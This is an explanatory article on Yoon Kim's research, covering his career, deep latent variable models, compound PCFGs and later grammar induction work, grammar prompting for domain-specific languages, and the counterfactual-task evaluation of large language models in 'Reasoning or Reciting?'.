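# Yoon Kim's research from latent structure to efficient architectures and the study of language models

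## Background: Kim's career and his case for latent variables

Yoon Kim is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. In his Harvard thesis, *Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2020), he argued for neural networks with explicit hidden structure, meaning variables inside the model that represent, for example, a parse tree or the match between a word and its translation. His group at MIT now works mostly on making large language models more efficient to train and run, and on finding out where they fail. Those models have no parse trees built into them, which raises the question of whether Kim gave up explicit structure or put it somewhere else.

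### From finance to MIT

Kim earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and economics at Cornell in 2009. He then worked as an analyst at Morgan Stanley and Barclays Capital, and as a data scientist at the insurer American International Group from 2012 to 2016, according to his curriculum vitae. While working, he also earned master's degrees in statistics at Columbia (2012) and data science at New York University (2015). He recalls in his thesis that Slav Petrov's class at NYU introduced him to NLP. He did his doctorate at Harvard under Alexander Rush, with summer internships at Facebook, DeepMind and Google.

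His next job was at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. His CV lists the start date as June 2019, probably a mistake for 2020. He was an intern at Google in the summer of 2019, and NYU Computer Science introduced him as a fifth-year doctoral student in February 2020, in *Deep Learning and Language Structure* (2020). MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* also places the move after his PhD. He joined the MIT faculty in July 2021, as Harvard SEAS had announced in *2 alumni join MIT faculty* (2021), and became an associate professor in July 2025.

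Some of Kim's early work used no linguistic structure, and he was already working on efficiency by 2016. His *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) classifies sentences by sliding small pattern detectors along the words, without a parse tree or any other linguistic structure. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), written with Rush, trains a small translation network on the output of a large one, so that the small network, which needs less computation, can do the translating.

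### The basic terms, with one example

Training data alone do not determine how a model handles a new sentence. That also depends on its inductive bias, the preferences of a model or learning method that shape how it generalizes beyond its training data. For example, a model that groups words into phrases will tend to generalize over those phrases, while one that looks only at neighboring words will generalize over patterns of adjacent words.

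One way to build in such a preference is a latent variable, a quantity that a model assumes but never observes. Take the phrase "old men and women". In one parse tree "old" applies to "men and women" together, so everybody is old. In another it applies to the men only. A reader sees four words and no tree. Call the words $x$ and the tree $z$, and suppose that a toy grammar gives the first tree, together with the words, a joint probability $p(x,z)$ of 0.006, and the second 0.002. If the grammar allows no other tree, the probability of the phrase is the sum:

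$$p(x) = \sum_z p(x,z) = 0.006 + 0.002 = 0.008.$$

Dividing each joint probability by this sum gives the posterior, the probability of each value of the latent variable given the data. The posterior is 0.006/0.008 = 0.75 for the first tree and 0.25 for the second. Under this grammar, the reading in which the women are old is three times as probable as the other, although nobody has labeled the phrase with a tree.

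The posterior also drives learning. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed sentences more probable, and in the thesis Kim derives the direction of each adjustment:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta) = \sum_z p(z \mid x;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(x,z;\theta).$$

Each tree affects the parameters in proportion to its posterior probability, so in the example the first tree has three quarters of the weight and the second has one quarter. Over many sentences, rules that help account for a lot of text gain probability, and the model can learn a grammar without any annotated trees. That grammar may be bad, because the objective depends on how probable the sentences are and not on whether its trees match the ones linguists would draw.

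Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is the geometric mean, over all the words in the text, of the inverse of the probability the model gives each word. For the four-word phrase it is $0.008^{-1/4}$, or about 3.3, as if the model had been choosing among 3.3 equally likely words at each position. Real text is much harder to predict, and an ordinary neural language model in Kim's thesis scored 86.2 on a standard English test set.

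Attention is a network operation that builds a weighted average of earlier items, with weights computed from the items themselves. Before writing each word, a translation network scores every word of the source sentence. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. If two source words score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the network uses a blend of both words in those proportions. This blending is called soft attention, whereas hard attention assumes that only one source word is relevant, treats its identity as a latent variable, and picks a single word.

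### What latent variables cost

By 2018, a good language model did not need latent variables. Recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word while updating an internal state, predicted text so well that even *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) warned readers that "we will need a very good reason" to introduce latent variables.

The cost lies in the sum over $z$. Two trees are easy to add up, but a sentence of 20 words has about 1.8 billion possible binary trees, and a latent variable that is a continuous vector has infinitely many values. For some models a clever algorithm still gives the exact total. For most of those with neural networks inside, none does, and the usual way out is variational inference: replace the true posterior with a manageable guess $q(z)$, and maximize a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability,

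$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}.$$

With the toy phrase and a guess of one half for each tree, the right-hand side is −4.97, while the true value is ln 0.008, or −4.83. The gap of 0.14 measures how far the guess is from the posterior, and it falls to zero when $q$ is 0.75 and 0.25. In the amortized version, a second neural network takes each sentence as input and outputs the guess, so there is no need to fit a new one separately for each sentence. Kim found that this method often failed on language without modification, and each of the four main chapters of the thesis develops a different extension of it.

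In return, the modeler can choose how much to assume. The simplest model in the thesis puts each sentence in one of several hidden clusters, and each cluster has a table with the probability of every word. Replacing the table with a neural network that takes the cluster as its input keeps the assumption that words are independent of one another given the cluster, but it changes learning because the clusters now share parameters. If the network also reads the preceding words, the model no longer assumes independence. Kim hoped that deep latent variable models could keep this modular structure, in which one can see and change what depends on what, while using neural networks to improve accuracy.

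### The "spirited defense"

Kim begins the last chapter of his thesis by conceding that, on performance alone, models that make no formal use of latent variables are "incredibly effective". Even someone who cares about alignments and phrases for their own sake could argue that a network captures them implicitly in its hidden layers, and Kim grants that the evidence points that way. The networks that had changed the field in 2018, among them BERT and the first GPT, learned from raw text before being adapted to particular tasks, and they absorbed a significant amount of linguistic knowledge without an explicit latent variable. He then offers "a spirited defense of latent variable models in contemporary NLP".

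Kim first argues that latent variable models can outperform ordinary deterministic networks if properly optimized, and his example is attention. Most researchers had thought soft attention better than hard attention, until three papers in 2018 found that the latent variable version could win with more careful training that used more computation. His claim was empirical and the evidence for it rather narrow, since it covered only one component of a network and one of the three papers was his own. It was also unclear whether the advantage would last as deterministic networks grew. The results in his thesis are mixed. The best grammar he learned from raw text had a perplexity of 196.3, far worse than the ordinary network's 86.2. A second, more flexible model trained on that grammar's trees did slightly better than the network, at 83.7.

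Kim also argues that treating a problem as an approximation to a latent variable objective often yields insights. His example is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Once researchers had interpreted dropout as optimizing a latent variable objective, they found ways to extend and improve it. Because this is an observation about the history of the field, it holds even if nobody deploys a latent variable model again.

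Kim words the argument from access more cautiously, saying "it would be ideal" to have direct, explicit access to linguistic structure, for the sake of interpretability, transparency, control and transfer to new tasks. To find a tree inside BERT, a researcher has to train another model to read it off the hidden layers, whereas in a model with a latent tree the researcher knows where to look. Kim is mostly stating what one should want from a model, and that seems reasonable. But a tree that is easy to find may still be wrong. Trees from four training runs of Kim's best grammar learner scored only 66.8 out of 100 for agreement with one another, so at least some of their structure was an accident of the run.

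The case for latent variables is strongest for control, at least in one sense of the word. If the latent variable ranges only over valid parse trees, every analysis the model gives will be a valid parse tree, whatever the training data. Control can also mean that a user can change the variable and get the intended change in the text, but only experiments can show whether this works.

Kim's case for latent variables depends most on their value as a principled way to inject inductive bias, which he calls "crucial for learning and generalization". The right bias, he argues, can allow a model to learn from less data, make up for some wrong assumptions elsewhere in the model, and let interesting structure emerge. This works only if the built-in preferences suit the language and text is scarce enough for them to matter, and neither condition was certain to hold. Kim notes that context-free grammars,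 the starting point for his own grammar learner, cannot describe every construction in human languages. The pretrained networks in his concession had also learned from very large amounts of raw text, and built-in preferences help least when text is plentiful.

Kim also had a scientific motive, which BERT's success did not affect. He writes in the thesis that learning a grammar from text could give insight into how people acquire language. He emphasized this more in talks. At NYU in February 2020 he proposed two projects, using linguistic structure to improve neural networks and using neural networks to discover linguistic structure. That October, in a talk to the Stanford NLP Group, he began with children, who have little trouble learning the syntax of their native language although no one ever shows them a parse tree. For a child, then, the tree is a latent variable. The comparison is a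 good argument for studying how a learner gets syntax from unannotated language, but a weaker one for building trees into a model, since it leaves open whether the learner needs a tree variable from the start or could manage with something more like BERT.

### How Kim has described his interests

Kim continued to work on the subject at MIT. In April 2022 he presented methods for finding grammar in raw text, in a talk that Harvard Linguistics announced as *Corpus-driven discovery of linguistic structures with neural networks* (2022). By March 2024 he was putting the question more tentatively, asking in his abstract for Oregon State University's *Large Language Models & Symbolic Structures* what role "(if any)" symbolic structures could play in the era of large language models.

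The short descriptions of his research moved in the same direction. In MIT EECS's *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships*, on appointments effective July 2021, his subjects include making large models more efficient to train and run, learning when data are scarce, neuro-symbolic approaches (which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules), grounded language learning, and the links between how computers and people process language. In its 2025 promotion notice, the department reused the description's opening and the item on efficiency but replaced the other subjects with the limitations of large language models and ways to enhance their capabilities.

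His homepage seems to have changed in much the same way, though the evidence is weaker. An old version survives in an undated third-party copy, *Yoon Kim*, which must be from between 2021 and 2025 because it calls him an assistant professor, the title he held in those years. Its four listed interests include "symbolic mechanisms for controlling and augmenting neural networks" and the connection to human language processing. By 2026 Kim's homepage listed only two: efficient training and deployment, and the limits and capabilities of AI systems. Schmidt Sciences' profile for a fellowship he received in 2024, also titled *Yoon Kim*, likewise describes his subject as "efficient and capable AI systems" and the funded project as a search for more efficient architectures.

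The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile *Yoon Kim* does not fit this account, because it still lists his interests as efficiency, human language processing, and neuro-symbolic techniques "to imbue humanlike inductive biases to computational models". The page was updated after July 2025, since it links to a news story from that month, but the description of his interests may be older. The profile is therefore weak evidence that he still holds to the older program.

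These lists are weak evidence. They are only a line or two long, some were written for funders or press offices, and Kim could drop a topic from his homepage without changing his mind about it. Efficiency was already first in the 2021 list. Kim also kept using latent variables after he dropped the label. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024), which Kim co-authored, has several language models write a text together. It treats the choice of which model generates each token (a word or piece of a word) as a latent variable.

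## Learning hidden structure: alignments, parse trees and grammars

### Structured attention

Ordinary attention scores each source word separately, without modeling how the words fit together. For a translation network to attend to a whole phrase, its other layers have to identify where the phrase begins and ends. In *Structured Attention Networks*, Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017) built an attention layer that ranges over whole structures instead of single positions. One version uses segmentations, which mark each word as selected or not and let the choice for one word depend on the choice for its neighbor. Another uses parse trees. The number of possible structures grows exponentially with sentence length, so the layer uses dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem once and reuses the answers. It computes the probability of each part of a structure across all possible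 structures and passes those probabilities to the next layer.

In the earlier example, "old men and women", suppose the tree in which everybody is old has a probability of 0.75 and the other tree has 0.25. A layer of this kind over phrase trees would pass on 0.25 as the probability that "old men" is a phrase, because only the second tree contains that phrase. The rest of the network could use this number without committing to either reading. The tree layer that Kim and colleagues built instead uses dependency trees, which link each word to one "head" word, so it passes on the probability of each link. Every step is differentiable, so the layer can learn from the final task alone, without parse trees in the training data.

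The biggest gain came on an artificial task, rewriting formulas such as (+ 2 3) as (2 + 3). For formulas nested four deep, a network with ordinary attention produced an average of 23.3% of the output before its first mistake, compared with 64.5% for one with the tree layer. The task suits the method because a formula is a tree. The evidence from real language was weaker. In Japanese-English translation, the segmentation layer helped when the input was unsegmented characters, but when another program had already split the Japanese into words, the improvement was too small to be meaningful.

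### Latent alignments and latent trees

Structured attention still blends the source words before it predicts anything. In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) treated the alignment, the choice of source word for the next target word, as a latent variable. If two source words have weights of 0.88 and 0.12, soft attention makes one prediction from a mixture of the words, while the latent variable model makes a prediction from each word and averages the predictions using those weights. Doing this for every source word is slow. Hard attention is faster because it samples one word, but it does so without using the target word that the model is trying to predict. During training, Deng and colleagues instead sampled from an inference network that takes the whole target sentence as input, and they also trained the model's own attention weights to be closer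 to that network's. On German-English translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 32.77 with soft attention to 33.30. Hard attention did worse than both. The gain is modest, and Deng and colleagues doubted that the method would carry over to the Transformer, the architecture that large language models now use, because the best Transformer translation models already made the equivalent of 150 attention choices per word.

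In *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, Kim, Rush and colleagues (2019) treated the parse tree as a latent variable. Their model generates a sentence and its binary tree together. At each step it either produces a word or joins the last two pieces into a phrase. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, which makes the sum over trees intractable, and little in the model favors sensible trees over trivial ones. They therefore trained it on trees sampled from a simpler inference network, a parser that scores each possible phrase separately. The variational bound encourages the two models to agree on trees, so the parser's restrictions also affect the trees that the larger model learns. When they tried a parser without those restrictions, it gave every sentence the same left-branching shape. On English newspaper text, the model had a perplexity of 90.6, compared with 93.2 for an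 ordinary recurrent network. Its trees had an F1 score of 40.7 out of 100, which measures how well their phrases matched those in human-annotated trees. The model relied heavily on punctuation, and without it, its trees were no better than those from a rule that always branches to the right.

### How the compound PCFG works

In *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019) returned to a much more restricted kind of grammar for their next model. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rewrite rules with probabilities. The rules turn a start symbol into a phrase symbol, a phrase symbol into two further symbols, and a word-class symbol into a word. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. "Context-free" means that the options for rewriting a symbol, and their probabilities, depend only on that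 symbol, not on the words around it.

Grammar induction is the task of learning such a grammar from raw sentences. Kim and colleagues started with 30 phrase symbols and 60 word-class symbols, none with a preassigned meaning. These symbols allow 243,000 splitting rules, and training must determine which are useful for English.

The traditional method stores a separate number for each rule. Researchers had been getting poor results from it since the early 1990s, and Kim could not make it work either. His neural PCFG gives each symbol an embedding, a vector of 256 learned numbers, and computes the rule probabilities from these vectors. For a rule that splits $A$ into $B$ and $C$,

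$$\pi_{A\to BC} = \frac{\exp(u_{BC}^\top w_A + b_{BC})}{\sum_{B'C'} \exp(u_{B'C'}^\top w_A + b_{B'C'})},$$

where $w_A$ is the embedding of the parent, $u_{BC}$ is a vector for the pair of children, and $b_{BC}$ is a learned constant. Symbols with similar embeddings have similar rule probabilities, so what the model learns about one symbol can carry over to another. The grammar itself is as context-free as before.

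The compound PCFG adds a vector $z$ of 64 numbers, which the model draws from a normal distribution once for each sentence. The network takes $z$ together with the symbol embeddings and outputs rule probabilities for that sentence alone:

$$\pi_{z,\,A\to BC} \propto \exp(u_{BC}^\top [w_A; z] + b_{BC}),$$

where $[w_A; z]$ is the two vectors placed end to end. In the example that Kim and colleagues give, a sentence with the verb "watched" is likely to have a movie as its object. A simple PCFG like theirs expands the verb and the object separately and cannot easily link the two words. In the compound version both expansions depend on $z$, so some values of $z$ can make "watched" and "movie" probable together. The name is "a slight misnomer", as a footnote admits, because the model is no longer context-free in the usual sense.

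Training needs the probability of each sentence, which means adding up over all trees and all values of $z$. Once $z$ is fixed, the trees are manageable, because what remains is an ordinary PCFG and the inside algorithm can sum over its trees exactly. Let $\beta_{ij}^A$ be the probability that symbol $A$ produces words $i$ to $j$. The algorithm starts with single words and builds up:

$$\beta_{ij}^A = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \sum_{B,C} \pi_{A\to BC}\; \beta_{ik}^B\; \beta_{k+1,j}^C.$$

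Here $k$ is the last word of the left-hand part. In a 20-word sentence, there are 1,330 ways to choose a stretch of words and a place to split it, so the algorithm works through those instead of the 1.8 billion trees.

There is no such shortcut for $z$. An inference network (here an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network) reads the sentence and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q(z \mid x)$, which approximates the posterior of $z$. Training then maximizes the right-hand side of

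$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term measures how well the grammar predicts the sentence when $z$ comes from the inference network. For each sampled $z$, the inside algorithm computes $\log p(x \mid z)$ by summing over all trees, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over samples. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q(z \mid x)$ is from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution of $z$ before seeing the sentence. It is zero if the network's output matches the prior, and it grows as $z$ carries more information about the sentence. Subtracting it penalizes that information. Without this penalty, the network could produce whatever $z$ made each training sentence most probable, even if that $z$ was very unlikely under the prior.

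### What the grammar found

Kim trained the models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* sentences with trees by linguists, and on a Chinese equivalent. He removed the punctuation and withheld the trees from training. Kim reports these F1 scores in his thesis, and for the learned grammars they are means of four runs:

| Model | English F1 | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 19.2 | 15.7 |
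| Always branch right | 39.5 | 20.0 |
| Scalar PCFG (one number per rule) | under 35 | under 15 |
| Neural PCFG | 50.8 | 25.7 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| Best possible with binary trees | 84.3 | 81.1 |

The best possible score is below 100 because these grammars always split a phrase in two, while linguists' trees include phrases with three or more parts. The scalar PCFG did worse than a baseline that always branches right. Since the neural PCFG makes the same context-free assumptions as the scalar PCFG, its lead of more than 15 points in English must come from easier learning rather than a richer kind of grammar. The vector $z$ added another 4.4 points in English and 10.3 in Chinese.

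These scores are slightly inflated because Kim chose the size of the grammar and some other settings by checking F1 on annotated English validation trees. He concedes that the English results are "arguably not fully unsupervised in the strictest sense". The scores also varied between runs, and the best compound PCFG reached 60.1.

Some of the 30 phrase symbols matched categories that linguists use. One of the compound PCFG's most common symbols marked a noun phrase in 98.2% of the cases where it marked a real phrase. The model found 74.7% of all noun phrases but only 41.7% of verb phrases, which tend to be longer. The vector $z$ seemed to capture the topic. Among phrases given the same tree, "by the company's new board" was at one end of the main direction of variation in $z$ and "above the treasury's five-year note" was at the other. Kim suggests that the model may use trees as templates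 and $z$ to fill them in.

Besides predicting text poorly, the compound PCFG failed a test of grammaticality judgments, in which a model has to give the higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair such as "the senators near the assistant are old" and the same sentence with "is". It chose correctly 50.7% of the time, about as often as a coin would. Kim then used the trees from its best run to train a recurrent neural network grammar, the more flexible model from his earlier paper, and afterwards fine-tuned that model without trees:

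| Model | Perplexity | Grammaticality | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 86.2 | 60.9% | – |
| Compound PCFG, best run | 196.3 | 50.7% | 60.1 |
| Network grammar trained on its trees | 89.8 | 70.0% | 58.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 83.7 | 76.1% | 66.9 |
| Network grammar trained on linguists' trees, after fine-tuning | 78.3 | 76.1% | 72.8 |

The fine-tuned model judged grammaticality as well as one trained on linguists' trees. The quality of the trees mattered, since the same procedure with trees from two other unsupervised systems gave only about 62% accuracy. This is probably the best evidence in the thesis that hidden structure can improve a language model, although the comparison was with a small LSTM and used a small amount of text. It also suggests using a restricted model to find the trees and a flexible one to make use of them.

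### Why a better predictor found worse trees

Kim tried to close the perplexity gap by letting each word's probability depend on all the words before it, through an LSTM, as well as on the tree and $z$. The new model almost matched the perplexity of an ordinary neural language model, but its parsing F1 fell to about 25, far below the right-branching baseline and not much above random trees.

This probably happened because the model no longer needed the trees. In the compound PCFG, words can depend on each other only through the tree and $z$. This restriction leads the model to learn good trees, because a tree that groups the right words makes the sentence more probable. Once an LSTM predicts each word from the preceding ones, a good tree adds little to that probability, so training barely favors it over a bad one. Kim gives this result only in a footnote, with few details, but it agrees with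 the earlier paper, where the unrestricted parser also learned trivial trees.

The restriction was not enough on its own, since the scalar PCFG was also context-free and still failed. A higher likelihood also does not always mean better trees, even in a restricted grammar. In earlier work that Kim cites, researchers trained a PCFG on linguists' trees and then continued training it on raw text. The text became more probable under the grammar, but the grammar moved away from the one learned from the trees.

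The method also took far more time and memory to train than grammar learners based on ordinary neural language models. The running time of the inside algorithm grows with the cube of sentence length. Going from 20 words to 40 raises the number of ways to choose a span of words and split it from 1,330 to 10,660, and the algorithm has to go through all the splitting rules for each one. The results depended on the random seed, the size of the grammar, the design of the network layers and the optimization method.

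### Grammar induction after the thesis

Songlin Yang, later the lead author of Kim's linear attention papers, worked on faster PCFG inference before coming to MIT. At ShanghaiTech University, Yang, Zhao and Tu (2021), in *PCFGs Can Do Better*, dealt with the cost of adding symbols. In a standard PCFG that cost is cubic too, because there is a rule for every combination of a parent and two children. They wrote the table of rule probabilities as a sum of $d$ simple products,

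$$\pi_{A\to BC} = \sum_{r=1}^{d} U_{Ar}\, V_{Br}\, W_{Cr},$$

which lets the inside algorithm process the left and right children separately and never build the full table. The cost then grows at most with the square of the number of symbols. With 250 phrase symbols and 500 word classes, their grammar beat the compound PCFG by 1.4 points of mean F1.

Yang and Kim then worked on the problem together at MIT. In *Simple Hardware-Efficient PCFGs with Independent Left and Right Productions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) restricted the grammar further by making the two children of a symbol independent of each other. With 128 symbols, this grammar had an F1 of 51.1, against 56.7 for a neural PCFG of the same size. But the neural PCFG ran out of memory at 256 symbols, while the simpler grammar could have 8,192 on a single graphics processor (GPU). With 4,096 symbols it reached an F1 of 65.1 and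 a perplexity of 132.5, both better than the compound PCFG's. Better prediction therefore does not have to lower F1, provided that the extra power comes from more symbols and not from a mechanism that bypasses the tree.

Part of the speed came from FlashInside, a version of the inside algorithm that moves less data in and out of GPU memory. It follows the approach of FlashAttention, a fast way of computing ordinary attention. On 40-word sentences with 512 symbols, it ran 44 times as fast as a standard implementation. By then, Kim's work on grammars was also work on efficiency. But Liu and colleagues did not expect PCFGs to rival neural language models, because of the same context-free assumption that helps PCFGs find trees.

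Adding symbols to a grammar helps only if they play different roles. *Probability Distribution Collapse* (2025) identifies a common failure in which different symbols end up with nearly identical rule probabilities, so a large grammar behaves like a much smaller one. Reducing this collapse allowed far smaller grammars to compete with large ones, though training still required a lot of computation.

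Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, attribute the collapse partly to the neural networks that compute rule probabilities. These networks have to learn from raw text even that left and right children play different roles. The researchers replaced them with a fixed formula on the symbol embeddings that treats left and right children as separate relations from the start. This removed 99.94% of the parameters used for scoring rules and gave the best results so far in six languages. The change applies Kim's argument for inductive bias to the rule probabilities.

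Their English record also depends on a large language model, because it uses a 2025 training objective called SemInfo. Its inventors had found that likelihood becomes only weakly related to F1 as training goes on. SemInfo instead favors trees whose phrases carry much of the sentence's meaning, and it uses paraphrases written by a language model to estimate how much each phrase carries. This is a reasonable way to get better trees, but it makes the result less relevant to how a child could learn syntax from plain sentences.

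Yamaki and colleagues still consider explicit grammars useful for studying language acquisition and for languages with little text. They point out that extracting trees from large language models does not necessarily yield a grammar with reusable symbols and rules. Some other methods produce only trees. The one in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) compresses a sentence by merging its tokens and produces a tree as a by-product.

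*A Computational Operationalisation of Competing Maturational Theories of Syntactic Development* (2026) uses grammar induction to compare theories of how children acquire syntax, the scientific purpose that Kim had emphasized in his talks. It credits his 2019 work with "unprecedented F1 scores", but uses an older statistical method for its own experiments because neural methods such as his are harder to interpret. In the older method, the researchers supply the rules and the program learns only their probabilities.

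## Grammars as guides and tests of generalization in pretrained language models

In his talk at Oregon State University, Kim described how NLP had changed over the previous decade. Researchers used to have a system predict a parse tree or other symbolic structure, then use that structure for the task they cared about. Now they adapt a pretrained language model directly to the task, by further training or by prompting. Given this change, Kim asked what role, "if any", remained for symbolic structures. He answered that hierarchical alignments can help a translation system when there is little text to learn from, and that grammars written by experts can control what a large language model produces.

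### Hierarchical alignments for translation

*Hierarchical Phrase-based Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Wang, Titov and colleagues, 2022) trains two models together for translation. A parser splits the source sentence into phrases and puts them in the order the target language needs. An ordinary translation network learns to translate phrases of every size, from a few words to the whole sentence. The training data do not mark which phrases correspond, so the alignment is a latent tree, and Kim and his co-authors trained the system with a variational bound, as in his thesis. After training, a user can run the network alone or use it with the parser to build the translation out of phrases.

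On Cherokee-English translation, with about 12,000 sentence pairs for training, an ordinary network had a BLEU score of 9.1. The network trained alongside the parser scored 11.2 on its own and 13.6 with the parser. On its own, the network used no trees to translate, so training with them had improved the network itself, as Kim had hoped inductive bias would. But an older statistical system had already scored 14.5 on the same task. The method also helped much less when the network had already learned from translations between many languages, and with one such network it made Marathi and Bengali translation slightly worse.

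Keeping the parser lets a user add translation rules after training. The system translated the German film title "Aus dem Nichts" literally, as "Out of Nowhere". After Wang and colleagues added a rule with the film's English title, "In the Fade", the system used that title. This is control in the more demanding of the two senses, although the evidence is only a few examples. Training also required too much computation for large translation datasets.

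### Grammar prompting

Many programs accept commands only in a small artificial language of their own. A language model may have seen little or no text in that language, and a few examples in the prompt cannot cover all its syntax. In *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had the model write a small grammar before writing the command.

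One of their examples is a request to a calendar program: "Add meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 3PM". The model starts by writing only the rules that this request needs. In these rules, the one possible date is Wednesday, the one possible time is 3 PM, and an attendee is either Jean or the manager of another attendee:

`attendee ::= "FindManager(" attendee ")" | "Jean"`

It then writes a command that follows the rules:

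`CreateEvent(& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3))(attendee_? FindManager(Jean)))`

The small grammar narrows the options, but the model still has to choose among them. The attendee rule refers to itself, so it also permits Jean's manager's manager.

The model learns the format from 16 to 32 examples in its prompt, each with a request, a small grammar and a command. An expert has to write the full grammar of the language, but a program can then produce the small grammars by parsing each example command and keeping the rules used. A separate parser can also enforce the grammar. If the model writes "Jean's Manager", which the grammar does not allow, the parser cuts the command back to the last valid point and lists the permitted continuations, here `Jean` and `FindManager(`. The language model then picks the more probable one.

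On GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, the OpenAI model Codex wrote commands that returned the right answer 81.5% of the time with ordinary prompting and 88.9% with grammar prompting. Most of the gain came from having Codex write a grammar before the command, since grammar prompting scored 87.5% even without forcing the commands to follow it. Enforcing the full grammar on ordinary prompting raised the score only to 81.8%, because a command can follow the grammar and still be wrong. When the researchers gave Codex the correct small grammar for each question, it reached 96.8%, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from choosing the wrong rules.

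The compound PCFG had to find its rules in raw text, but here experts supply them, which removes the hardest part of grammar induction. This works because people designed the calendar language, so its grammar is correct by definition, but nobody has a complete grammar of English to put in a prompt. The small grammar resembles a latent variable because it comes between the request and the command. However, the examples in the prompt show what it should look like, and the model predicts one grammar instead of summing over all possible grammars.

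### Changing the rules to test a model

Explicit rules are also useful for testing a model that has none built in. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023; published at NAACL 2024), which Kim co-authored, examines whether language models learn general procedures or only the usual versions of tasks. It uses counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one default assumption changed.

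In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so one carries at nine instead of ten. The right-hand column gives 7 + 2 = nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The next column gives 2 + 6 + 1 = nine, so one again writes 0 and carries 1, and the answer is 100. The procedure is otherwise the one children learn for base 10, so a model that has learned addition in general should do about as well in both bases.

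The suite has 11 tasks. Besides addition, they include running and writing programs in a version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0, finding the subject and verb of English sentences with a changed word order, drawing objects upside down, and finding chords on a retuned guitar. A model might fail such a task only because it did not understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about the rule itself. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. After 28, for example, the answer is 30.

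They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. These are some of GPT-4's scores, in percent, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task and change | Usual version | Changed version | Check on the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running a program, positions counted from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logic, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
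| Locating objects, compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, one rule changed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

On the changed version of the chess task, GPT-4 scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, although it gave the pieces' new positions correctly every time it was checked. The other models also did much worse on most of the changed tasks, but they failed such checks more often, so GPT-4's results are the clearest evidence.

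GPT-4 also did better when the changed rule was a more common one. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are common in computing, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. It located 71% of the sets of objects correctly when the researchers swapped north and south, but only 23% when they swapped east and west. They suggest that this is because some plotting software has a vertical axis that runs downward.

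### What the gap means

Wu and colleagues concede that a changed task may be harder in itself. Sums have more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10, which could make addition harder, but the difference is tiny. If all pairs of two-digit numbers are equally likely, 61% of the sums have three digits in base 9 and 60% in base 10. The figure is 62.5% in base 8, yet GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9.

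The objection is stronger if it is about the method. A model might convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the sum back. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-8 addition into steps of this kind. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the model would turn the numbers into 25 and 56, add them to get 81, and turn 81 into 100. Each conversion adds a chance of error. Wu and colleagues discuss the same problem for melodies, where a model could recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it. They reply that relying on the extra steps may itself be a sign that the model has learned the usual version too narrowly. That is a reasonable answer, but a low score alone still doesn't show whether the cause is a narrow skill or a long calculation.

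People might also do worse in base 9, at least when rushed. The researchers expect that people could manage with enough time, but they did not test anyone.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can exist together in the same model, so a gap does not show that a model cannot reason. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, and models that were better at the usual version of a task were generally better at the changed one too. The results for adding longer numbers also support this conclusion. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. The researchers attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorization, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have memorized all the answers. It more likely had a procedure for addition that worked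 much better in base 10 than in other bases.

Including 16 worked examples in the prompt greatly improved accuracy in base 9, to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. The researchers emphasize that a gap remained and that the improvement was leveling off. The improvement seems just as important, because it suggests that GPT-4 could carry out most of the procedure but often did not do so without examples.

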